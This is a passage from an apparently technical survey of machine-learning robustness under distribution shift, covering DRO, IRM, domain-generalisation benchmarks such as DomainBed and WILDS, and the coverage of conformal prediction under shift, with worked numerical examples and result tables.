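Li, Mao and colleagues tested this with a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Running short costs more than overstocking, particularly for the second product. When the size of the shift in demand was known and its direction was drawn at random 500 times, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO's advantage over ERM was uneven because it protected the shop against higher demand for the second product, which could hurt when demand for the first rose instead.

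Another simulation covered ten stores that order stock before demand rises. When the user underestimated the rise, both robust methods, DRO and robust satisficing, generally reduced total cost. When the user overestimated it and early orders were cheap, DRO led to far too much stock and substantially higher costs than the other two methods. When early orders were expensive, DRO could beat robust satisficing. None of the three methods was best throughout, and too large a radius could be worse than no protection.

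### Experiments with graded shifts

Many standard tests of robustness compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on one shifted data set. This comparison cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the shift grows, or whether the better of two models remains better under a stronger shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy at more levels of shift by adding noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained models on clean images and images with the lowest level of noise, using empirical risk minimization (ERM) and more than 20 methods designed for shifted data.

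The table gives accuracy in percent at noise levels 4, 5 and 6 for a small network and a larger one, ResNet-50. For each method, the figures are averages over the three models, out of 20, that did best at level 4. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing known group, mixup trains on blends of images, and spectral decoupling penalises large outputs.

| Method | Small network: levels 4, 5, 6 | ResNet-50: levels 4, 5, 6 |
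|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8, 47.7, 26.5 | 97.4, 84.0, 54.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.0, 50.3, 29.9 | 82.4, 53.1, 30.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2, 84.1, 69.2 | 85.4, 49.2, 26.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7, 57.7, 35.7 | 97.8, 92.4, 76.5 |

All nine methods for which the paper lists these results lost between 22% and 73% of their level-4 accuracy by level 6. The specialised methods declined along with ERM, but by very different amounts. If the failure level is set at 70% accuracy, mixup fails one step later than ERM in the small network but one step earlier in ResNet-50, so testing only one network would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

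Some of these break points are uncertain. ERM's accuracy with ResNet-50 at level 6 varied by about 15 points between models, so a single training run could have given a quite different result. Model selection also matters, because a model picked for its accuracy at level 4 was often much worse at higher levels than models that were less accurate at level 4.

Visualisations suggested that the sudden drops occurred because ERM relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys. The method that did best under the strongest noise appeared to rely more on the digit's overall shape. The paper also reports that training on strongly shifted images sometimes protected a model against all milder shifts, but in other cases helped little or even reduced accuracy under them.

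These networks are small and old by current standards, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. More recent work has extended graded tests to systems that act. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark for robot control, changes the test conditions by adjustable amounts but keeps the task and the definition of success the same. It separates shifts present before the robot starts from changes that occur while it is working. For instance, a robot might work well in a dim room but fail if the lights go out halfway through.

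The steps in such tests rarely share a unit. Li, Hong and colleagues require only that a higher number mean a stronger shift of the same type. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the difficulty labels in existing benchmarks do not define a common degree of shift across environments, or across parts of the same environment. A robot that fails at level 3 for lighting and level 5 for friction is not necessarily more sensitive to lighting.

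The same paper measures performance loss as a percentage of the training score, but also keeps the raw scores. The raw scores are important because a method that falls from 90 to 72 loses a larger percentage (20%) than one that falls from 50 to 45 (10%), but still performs much better.

### Searching for the smallest harmful shift

In all these experiments, the tester chooses the type of shift and may miss a more harmful one. Coin-flip papayas broke the papaya rule only at a total variation distance of 0.18. A search over all shifts finds one that breaks it at 0.077, the limit of the guarantee, by moving 7.7% of the probability from papayas that the rule gets right to papayas that it gets wrong. A better proof therefore could not raise that limit.

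The stability measure of Namkoong and colleagues gives the break point directly. A tester can also find it with the method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, by finding the worst subset of a given size and shrinking that size until the loss passes the failure level. For the papaya rule, the loss passes that level when the subset is about 49% of the data, because a subset of that size can contain all the mistakes.

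The worst subset may be unrealistic, so the method lets the tester hold the distribution of some features fixed. In an example with two features, an unrestricted search selects the misclassified points furthest from the boundary. If only the distribution of the second feature given the first may shift, the search must leave the distribution of the first unchanged. A hospital could use this to ask how badly a change in test results would affect a model if the distribution of its patients' ages stayed the same.

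Similar searches can test a statistical conclusion instead of a prediction rule. *The s-value* (2021), by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, defines a measure of how easily a shift in the population could change an estimate's sign. If D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that brings the estimate to zero, the s-value is e^(−D). Suppose a treatment's individual effects are Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. D is then 0.125 and the s-value is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. With 10,000 patients, the estimate would be 50 standard errors from zero, so its sign in the original population would be practically certain. A modest change in the population could still reverse it, and more data from the original population would not make the conclusion more stable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also calculate separate values for shifts in single variables, which can help identify the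 variables that make a conclusion fragile.

Reweighting alone cannot create values that never occurred in the original data, so the measure of Blanchet and colleagues also lets the search change the data points themselves. Two settings determine how much each kind of change counts, and the search mostly alters data points or shifts the mix of subpopulations, depending on which counts less. Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks trained by ERM, by adversarial training and by a version of ERM that gives more weight to high losses. They set the failure level at an average cross-entropy loss of 3, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 5%. A model's stability at such an extreme level may differ from its stability at the smaller loss that a user would already find unacceptable.

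For a neural network, a numerical search may miss the smallest harmful shift. Any harmful shift it finds sets an upper bound on the break point, but finding none below a certain size does not prove that the model is safe up to that size.

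## Comparing specialised algorithms with ordinary training on real shifts

A tester who adds noise to images knows how large the shift is, but it may not resemble any shift that occurs in real use. Many researchers instead use data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or product reviewers, and call each source a domain or an environment. In domain generalisation, a learner gets labelled data from some domains and must predict labels in a domain it has never seen. Ordinary training (ERM) simply pools the data from all the training domains. Many specialised algorithms are meant to do better, but careful comparisons have often found little or no improvement.

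### Running a fair comparison

A fair comparison holds out whole domains. If a tester pools scans from five hospitals and splits them at random, every hospital appears in both the training and the test data, so the result is weak evidence of performance at a sixth. The same problem can occur within a domain when one person's recordings are split between training and validation data. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, studied models that use a phone's motion sensors to infer whether its owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. They held out a whole domain for the test and kept each person's recordings together when they split the other domains into training and validation data.

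Every algorithm, including ERM, should also get the same tuning effort. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried each method on each data set with its default settings and with 10 random alternatives.

The tester must then choose among these settings without looking at the test domain. If an algorithm's test accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between equally good settings, the best of 20 test scores will be about 3.7 points above the average through luck alone. The usual rule is training-domain validation, which picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Another rule, which takes more computation, holds out each training domain in turn. Both can fail if a misleading cue works in all the training domains, because the cue will also raise the validation score.

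Accuracy also varies with the random seed. If its standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, the difference between two algorithms has a standard error of about 1.6 points even when the tester averages three runs of each, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

The tester should report accuracy in the worst domain or group as well as the average. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, models diagnosed motor faults under four operating conditions, with each condition serving once as the unseen domain. Ordinary training (ERM) had an average accuracy of 69.9%, but only 42.3% in the hardest condition. The specialised method SimMMDG raised the average to 73.8% but left the hardest condition at 42.3%. Another specialised method, MOOSA, raised the average to 78.2% and the hardest condition to 51.1%.

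### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, one of the best-known specialised algorithms, with the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photos stand on grass and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to recognise the landscape and then misclassifies cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that the background is unreliable, but ERM discards this clue when it pools the photos.

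IRM looks for a representation of the inputs, such as a set of features computed by a network, for which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e, Φ the representation and w the classifier that uses it. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises the loss on top of Φ in every environment e.

Each of these conditions contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the objective hard to compute. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the conditions with a penalty:

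minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a number that multiplies its output. If a value of w slightly different from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there and incurs a penalty. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

Their main numerical example has two inputs. X₁ is a cause of the target Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

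Y = X₁ + noise with variance s, and X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The variance of X₁ is also s, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best predictor that uses both inputs gives X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1), so the weight differs between environments. If the predictor uses only X₁, the best weight for X₁ is 1 in both environments.

ERM gives X₂ a weight of 15/16 and has an average squared error of 0.94. The invariant predictor, which predicts Y = X₁, has an average error of 15, sixteen times as large. It does better than ERM only when the link between Y and X₂ breaks. In a new environment where s is 10 and X₂ is held at 100, ERM's error rises to about 8,800, while the invariant predictor's is 10. Minimising the worst error over the two training environments would not help, because it gives X₂ an even larger weight, 20/21.

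In this example, X₁ and the constant zero are the only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments. X₁ has the lower loss, so IRMv1 finds it if λ is large enough. But with λ below about 41, even ERM's solution has a lower IRMv1 objective than X₁. Training-domain validation would also choose ERM's solution, because held-out data from the training environments have the same useful link between Y and X₂. A user who selects λ in the usual way may therefore choose one so small that IRMv1 behaves like ERM.

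### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear problems. The target must be a linear function of some stable hidden variables plus independent noise, and the observed inputs must be a linear mixture of these variables and unstable ones. If there are d observed inputs and the representation has rank r (the number of independent features it keeps), a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided that there are more than

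d − r + d/r

training environments and they differ enough from one another. For 100 inputs and a rank of 10, this means more than 100 environments. For a rank of 50, more than 52 are enough. Two random halves of one data set do not count as different environments, because they have the same distribution.

In the paper's simulations, IRM did well with far fewer training environments than the proof requires. With 20 inputs and three environments, it was usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM at recovering the true weights. But the paper could not extend the proof to non-linear representations, which are the main reason to use a neural network.

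Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold on the number of training environments for a simpler linear model of classification. The features in each class are Gaussian. Some are invariant, meaning their relation to the label is the same in every environment, and the other dₑ are environmental, meaning that relation varies. With unlimited data from each training environment, and apart from degenerate cases, IRM's best solution is the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more than dₑ training environments.

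The example of cows and camels shows what goes wrong with too few environments. Suppose each photo is described by three features, the greenness and brightness of the background and the shape of the animal. All three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the two animals are equally common. Shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels everywhere. In one country, greenness averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and brightness is uninformative. In the other country, brightness has those averages and greenness is uninformative.

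Neither background feature is invariant, but their sum averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels in both countries, with the same spread, so IRM's constraint allows a classifier to use it. In training, a classifier that uses shape alone is right 84% of the time, and one that uses shape and the sum is right 96% of the time, so IRM selects the second. In a new country where the averages of the sum are reversed, the second classifier's accuracy falls to 28%, while the first's stays at 84%. The paper also shows that a predictor that ignores every invariant feature can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the invariant predictor. In this example, the sum alone is right 92% of the time in training.

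Adding a third training country where greenness and brightness both average 2 for cows and −2 for camels would solve the problem here, because no combination of the two features would then look the same in all three countries. But photographs may have thousands of environmental features, and data sets rarely include that many environments.

For non-linear problems, the paper constructs a predictor that matches the invariant predictor on nearly all training data. The constructed predictor uses only invariant features inside a ball around the centre of each training environment, and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features and balls of moderate size, fewer than one training input in a trillion falls outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference between the two predictors. In an environment far enough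 from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the balls. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the constructed predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs.

This proves that a bad solution can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective, so a low penalty alone can't guarantee a good solution in general. It doesn't prove that training a real network would find such a bad solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including methods that penalise differences in loss between environments. They add that training environments covering the whole range of possible ones could restore the guarantee, but ERM or DRO should then do just as well.

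### Benchmarks from 2020 to 2023

Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, published the first influential comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in 2020. They built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, and ran ERM and the specialised algorithms with the same networks and random search for settings. They also compared three rules for selecting models, one of which used data from the test domain, and argued that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, quote the main finding that, with careful tuning, no algorithm in the suite beat ERM's average by more than 1%.

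WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, covers ten data sets with shifts that occurred in practice, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and photos from new wildlife cameras. Models did substantially worse on the new domains than on the ones they were trained on, and the specialised methods of the time did not close the gap. One task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review by a reviewer who is not in the training data. Zhu and colleagues list these scores for the task from the public leaderboard. The last column is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

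| Method | Average accuracy | 10th-percentile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |

Two benchmarks from 2023 extended these comparisons to tables of data, such as medical, financial and census records. TableShift, by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, has 15 yes/no prediction tasks. Robust methods could reduce the gap in accuracy between old and new data, but doing so lowered accuracy on the old data. WhyShift, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, covered five data sets and 86,000 model configurations, and classified shifts by what had changed. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common type, although much research had concentrated on changes in the inputs.

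### Finding out what has changed

With some labels from the new domain, a tester can estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from each type of change. Suppose a model's error is 10% for younger patients and 20% for older ones. At the hospital where it was trained, 80% of patients are younger, so the overall error is 12%. At a new hospital, half are younger, so the error would be 15% if only the mix of ages had changed. If the error is actually 25%, the change in ages explains 3 of the 13 extra percentage points. The other 10 come from differences within the age groups, such as a changed relation between symptoms and disease or a change in some other input that the tester has not taken into account.

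If only the inputs change, one rule may be right in all domains, and ordinary training can find it given a flexible model and enough varied data. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, there may be no such rule, as with the new variety of green papaya.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) separates label shift from changes in what the inputs for each label look like. Its bound on the error in a new domain is the training error plus a term for each kind of change. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones, and the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 50% while each group's inputs look the same as before. The training error is 3.8% and the label-shift term is 8.8%, so the bound is 12.6%. The actual error is 11%.

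The paper also proposes a training method that aligns the features of each class across domains, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy. But its theoretical support for the alignment is weak. The proof bounds the distance between the old and new features by the sum of the alignment loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. Two distributions in that space can't be further apart than its diameter, so the bound holds however badly the features are aligned.

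### Results from 2026

Dong and colleagues ran a comparison like DomainBed for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight specialised methods, and selected models by training-domain validation. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains after training on several others. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on data from the target domain.

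| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The paper calls the gains over ERM marginal, which seems too pessimistic for motor faults and kitchen actions. The second column does overstate the specialised methods' gains, because it shows the best of eight, chosen after seeing the results. But three of the eight, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and input type with several training domains. MOOSA's gains ranged from 1 to 8.3 points. Its extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one type of input from another, need no additional labels.

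A method's success in one task still did not reliably predict its success in another. MBCD was best for kitchen actions from video and sound but worst for motor faults, where it fell slightly below ERM. The ranking also changed when the researchers blurred the video in the human, animal and cartoon task. Every method lost between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh.

Napoli and Borin's study of phone sensors is much larger, with 410,400 training runs. They compared ERM with twelve other training objectives and varied the network, its initial weights and its internal structure. The unseen domain was either a different data set or a different position of the phone on the body. ERM's average accuracy was about 68% on new data sets and 48% on new positions, even though the people, the device and the recording procedure were the same for every position.

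When the researchers changed only the training objective, none of the twelve alternatives did significantly better than ERM on average in either kind of test, and several did significantly worse on new data sets. ERM++, a version of ERM with a better training procedure, came closest. It scored 0.8 points higher than ERM on new data sets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Combinations of changes did better. ERM++ with a module that adapts the network's filters to each input gained 2.9 points on new data sets. The best combination for new positions, which also used pretrained weights, gained 4.9. But the study ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the unseen domains, so luck probably contributed to the top combinations' lead. The effect of the adaptive filters also varied between networks. On new data sets, they raised one network's accuracy by 5.7 points and lowered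 another's by 1.2.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy was lost through the selection rule. They evaluated each model 100 times during training and compared the version chosen by training-domain validation with the version that did best on the unseen domain. For leading pipelines that changed all three components, the chosen versions beat ERM by 2.3 points on new data sets, which was 53% of the 4.3 points the best versions would have gained. On new positions, they beat it by 2.0 points, or 26% of a possible 7.6. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the highest of 100 noisy scores is partly luck, but better selection rules might improve accuracy as much as better training objectives.

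### Large pretrained models

Most of these methods were developed when researchers trained relatively small networks on the benchmark's own domains. A large model already trained on a wide range of data can change the comparison considerably. Dong and colleagues tested how well CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, recognised the actions of humans, animals and cartoon characters. Without any training on the benchmark, its largest version reached 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method that used video and sound.

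The same model scored only 33% on the kitchen actions, where small differences in movement matter. The best general model on that task, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached 39.7%, well below ERM's 59.8%. These are older models, and current ones may do better. Even so, broad pretraining helped these models much more with a change of visual style than with an unfamiliar kind of task.

Models such as CLIP also complicate the rule that the test domain must be new. CLIP's training data probably included many cartoons from the web, so its success on cartoons is useful to a practitioner but is little evidence of how it would handle a domain missing from that data.

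Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from large pretrained models for PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With ordinary training (ERM), replacing a small DINOv2 model with a large one raised the average accuracy on unseen styles from 87.6% to 96.1%. Adding a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", raised the small model's accuracy by 1.4 points and the large model's by 0.2. With the largest CLIP model, accuracy was 98.6% with or without the description, so this benchmark leaves specialised methods little room for improvement.

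### Where extra information helps

Specialised methods have a clearer advantage when they use information that ERM ignores. Group DRO, for example, applies the worst-case objective described earlier to a fixed list of groups. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples it is used on after training.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). In one data set, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photos appear in front of water, so a network can do well on average by recognising the background. The groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. Group DRO alone did not solve the problem, because a large network can fit every training example, leaving almost no training loss in any group. With stronger regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data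 so closely, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks and kept average accuracy high.

This problem differs from predicting for an entirely new domain because the rare combination, a waterbird on land, occurs in the training data, and the label identifies it. In the Amazon task, all the test reviewers are new, and group DRO did slightly worse than ERM. It also did not significantly beat ERM in Napoli and Borin's study, where the groups were the training domains.

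Domain-informed ERM trains a model on each input together with a description of its domain, so the model can use information about a new domain. Zhu and colleagues studied this method under posterior drift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes across domains. Suppose two equally common groups of people disagree about which label, positive or negative, fits 30% of sentences, and a typical member of each group gives the group's usual answer 80% of the time. A model that sees only the sentence is right about half the time on the disputed sentences. A model that also knows the person's group is right on 80% of them, which raises its overall accuracy by 9 percentage points. The paper's general theorem guarantees at least 4.5 of those points.

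The theorem also explains why such information is often useless. If the same rule is best in every domain, a description of the domain can help only models too limited to represent that rule. This fits the small gains on PACS.

For Amazon reviews, the description consisted of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. This raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% and accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer from 55.1% to 56.4%. Another experiment used sentences that four or five people had rated on a five-point scale, along with details such as each person's age and the region where they grew up. ERM was 49.1% accurate, and domain-informed ERM was 90.5% accurate.

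The second result is surprisingly large. It implies that a few personal details explain most of the disagreement between raters, but a different method that used the same details reached only 54.2%. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. The Amazon result is a more cautious guide to what a user might gain.

### Accuracy on old and new data

If ERM is so hard to beat, one way to improve robustness might be to make models more accurate on ordinary data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports this approach. It compared many models on several image benchmarks and found that those with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. TableShift later found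 a similar trend in tabular data.

Testers can use the line relating ordinary models' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data as a baseline. Suppose the line predicts 70% accuracy on new data for a model with 90% on old data, and 81% for a model with 95%. A method that reaches 95% and 81% is better than one that reaches 90% and 70%, but it does no better on new data than an ordinary model with the same accuracy on old data. A method that reaches 90% and 75% is 5 points above the line's prediction, and researchers call this gain effective robustness.

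The relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, and it also fails in the cow and camel example. There, adding the background to the classifier raises accuracy in the training countries from 84% to 96% and lowers it in the reversed country from 84% to 28%. Across models that rely on the background to different degrees, accuracy in the reversed country would fall as accuracy in the training countries rose.

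*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines what the usual benchmarks measure. If models that exploit every cue in the training data also do best on the new data, the cues were probably still helpful there, or at least not very harmful. Such a benchmark cannot show whether an algorithm avoids misleading cues. Salaudeen and colleagues found this problem in most of the leading data sets they examined, so ERM's success on them does not show that it would still do well if the cues reversed.

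"Invariant Risk Minimization", the paper that introduced IRM, had used a test that does include a reversal. Its images of handwritten digits are coloured red or green, so that colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training but usually indicates the wrong label in the test. A random 25% of the labels are also flipped, so a model that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that relies on colour exceeds 75% in training but fails in the test.

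Whether a tester should use such a reversal depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital about to replace its scanners needs to know how its model will perform on real scans from the new machines, and ERM's record on similar shifts is relevant evidence. If the hospital suspects that its model identifies the ward from a mark on the scan, it should test the model on scans in which the mark and the disease no longer go together.

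## Measuring whether prediction sets keep their promised coverage

The methods compared so far return a single answer for each input. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any such model into a set of answers, such as a range of blood pressures or a short list of diagnoses. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user chooses, called the coverage. This guarantee makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even when the model is misspecified, although a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee can fail completely under distribution shift.

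### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration patients and wants to predict, with 90% coverage, how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

1. Train any model on other patients and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Give each calibration patient a score that is high when the model fits badly. For a numerical prediction, the usual score is the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth.
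3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration points and a permitted miss rate α, the general rule is to take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, return every value whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the model predicts a drop of 12 and the threshold is 3, the range is 9 to 15.

In classification, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to a label. The prediction set then contains every label whose probability is high enough.

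The proof starts by adding the new patient's score to the other 999, which makes 1,000 scores. If the new patient is no different from the rest, their score is equally likely to have any rank. It is therefore among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, and in that case the range contains the true value. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

This argument assumes only that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement.

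A tester can violate exchangeability by accident, even when the data distribution doesn't shift. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings, with a coverage target of 95%. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal prediction covered 96% of the readings from new engines. When they set aside readings at random, the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the calibration readings were too small. The predicted ranges became about a quarter narrower, and coverage fell to 90%.

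### Why coverage holds only on average

The promised 90% coverage is an average over all patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that a doctor's predictions can meet this guarantee and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients make up 5% of the total, the doctor can reach 90% overall by covering 94.7% of the others. Conditional coverage would rule this out by requiring 90% coverage for every possible combination of a patient's features.

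No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that if the features are continuous, any method with this guarantee must return ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input.

To see why, suppose a second population differs from the real one only in a tiny region around one exact combination of age, weight and test results. The region contains one patient in ten million, and there the drug lowers blood pressure by an absurd amount, such as a million. A sample of 1,000 patients has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including anyone from the region, so the data almost always look the same in both populations and lead to the same range. But the guarantee also applies to the second population, so the range must contain a million about 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other value, so every value must lie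 in the range about 90% of the time, which makes the expected length infinite.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A user can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99%, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most a tenth of it. With 999 calibration points, the threshold becomes the 990th smallest score instead of the 900th, which widens the range by 57% if the errors are Gaussian. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude one. A better guarantee is possible for a restricted family of groups, such as patients who resemble one another, but the ranges widen as the family becomes more complex.

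The hospital can calibrate separately for a few groups fixed in advance if each group has enough patients. A new score is below the largest of n calibration scores with probability n/(n + 1), so with four patients, a finite range can guarantee at most 80% coverage. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, found that separate calibration gave too little coverage in small groups. Using a single threshold for everyone gave too little coverage in groups where very large errors were more common than in the population.

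Calibrating each group separately can also make coverage less equal. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared twelve groups defined by race and education, with a coverage target of 90%. With a single threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate calibration raised coverage in the lowest group, non-Hispanic Black respondents with a college degree, to 92.5%. But it also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

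### Testing coverage under shift

A tester should measure coverage overall, within groups and over time, and report the size of the sets too, because sets that contain every possible answer always have 100% coverage. Coverage figures for small groups also need to be interpreted cautiously. If the true coverage is 90%, the measured figure has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 test cases and about 4 points with 50.

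Lawal and colleagues measured all four on seven engineering data sets, with a target coverage of 95%. Under their soft shift, the new data overlapped with the training data but usually contained more high values of one variable, such as temperature. Under the hard shift, the new values lay outside the training range, or conditions changed in another way, such as an engine developing a new type of fault. The table shows averages over the data sets. Width is a fraction of the full range of true values, and the last row is a baseline without conformal calibration.

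| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |

The conformal methods had no general advantage over the ensemble once the data shifted. The Gaussian process did best under the hard shift, but its ranges covered two thirds of all the values that occurred. In one data set, an uncalibrated Gaussian process reached 100% coverage, but its ranges were twice as wide as the span of true values and therefore useless to an engineer.

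Split conformal prediction used decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the training range. In a data set on buildings, the trees were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%. Heating demand rose with the extra glass but the predictions did not, and coverage fell to 3%. Calibration could not correct this because the calibration data included only cases in the range where the trees were accurate.

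Measuring coverage over time can reveal a failure that begins after deployment and that tests on earlier data miss. Lawal and colleagues calibrated an air-quality sensor on data from before December and followed it through the winter. On held-out hours from before December, every method they followed covered at least 93%. In each month from December to March, conformal quantile regression covered between 86% and 93% of the hours, while an uncalibrated Gaussian process covered between 69% and 74%.

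Coverage can fall even further short on medical data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on patients from the original data set, but between 21% and 25% on patients from another source, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing one of the two labels at random. The study attributes the 80% result to that model's poorly calibrated probabilities. However, the conformal guarantee does not require good probabilities, so chance or a fault in the procedure may be a better explanation.

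*KMM-CP* (2026) measured the average gap between actual and target coverage at targets from 50% to 90%. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, the gap was 0.4 percentage points after a random split and 18.3 points when the test molecules differed in structure from the calibration molecules.

### Weighting by a known density ratio

Under covariate shift, calibration points that resemble the new data should count for more. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by its input's density ratio. The new point also gets a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The method then adds up the weights from the lowest score upward and sets the threshold at the first score where the sum reaches 90% of the total. If the density ratio is correct and finite, the 90% guarantee holds again.

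One experiment used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings and was repeated 5,000 times. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test points when the training and test inputs had the same distribution, and 82.2% when the test distribution shifted. Weighting by the true density ratio restored coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial because the method relied mainly on a few heavily weighted points.

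The method can also return an infinite range. Suppose the 999 calibration points have an average weight of 1. If a new input has a weight above 111, it has more than 10% of the total weight, so no finite score reaches the 90% mark. Returning an infinite range amounts to abstaining on that input, as a PQ learner may do.

In six of Lawal and colleagues' data sets, weighting raised coverage under soft shift from 91% to 95%, and from 83% to 92% in the worst group. The weighted method also abstained on 26% of inputs on average. Using the exact density ratio instead of an estimate did not help, because the abstentions came from too few relevant calibration points. Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of inputs. In a data set on concrete strength, it answered only 3% of inputs and covered 67% of those.

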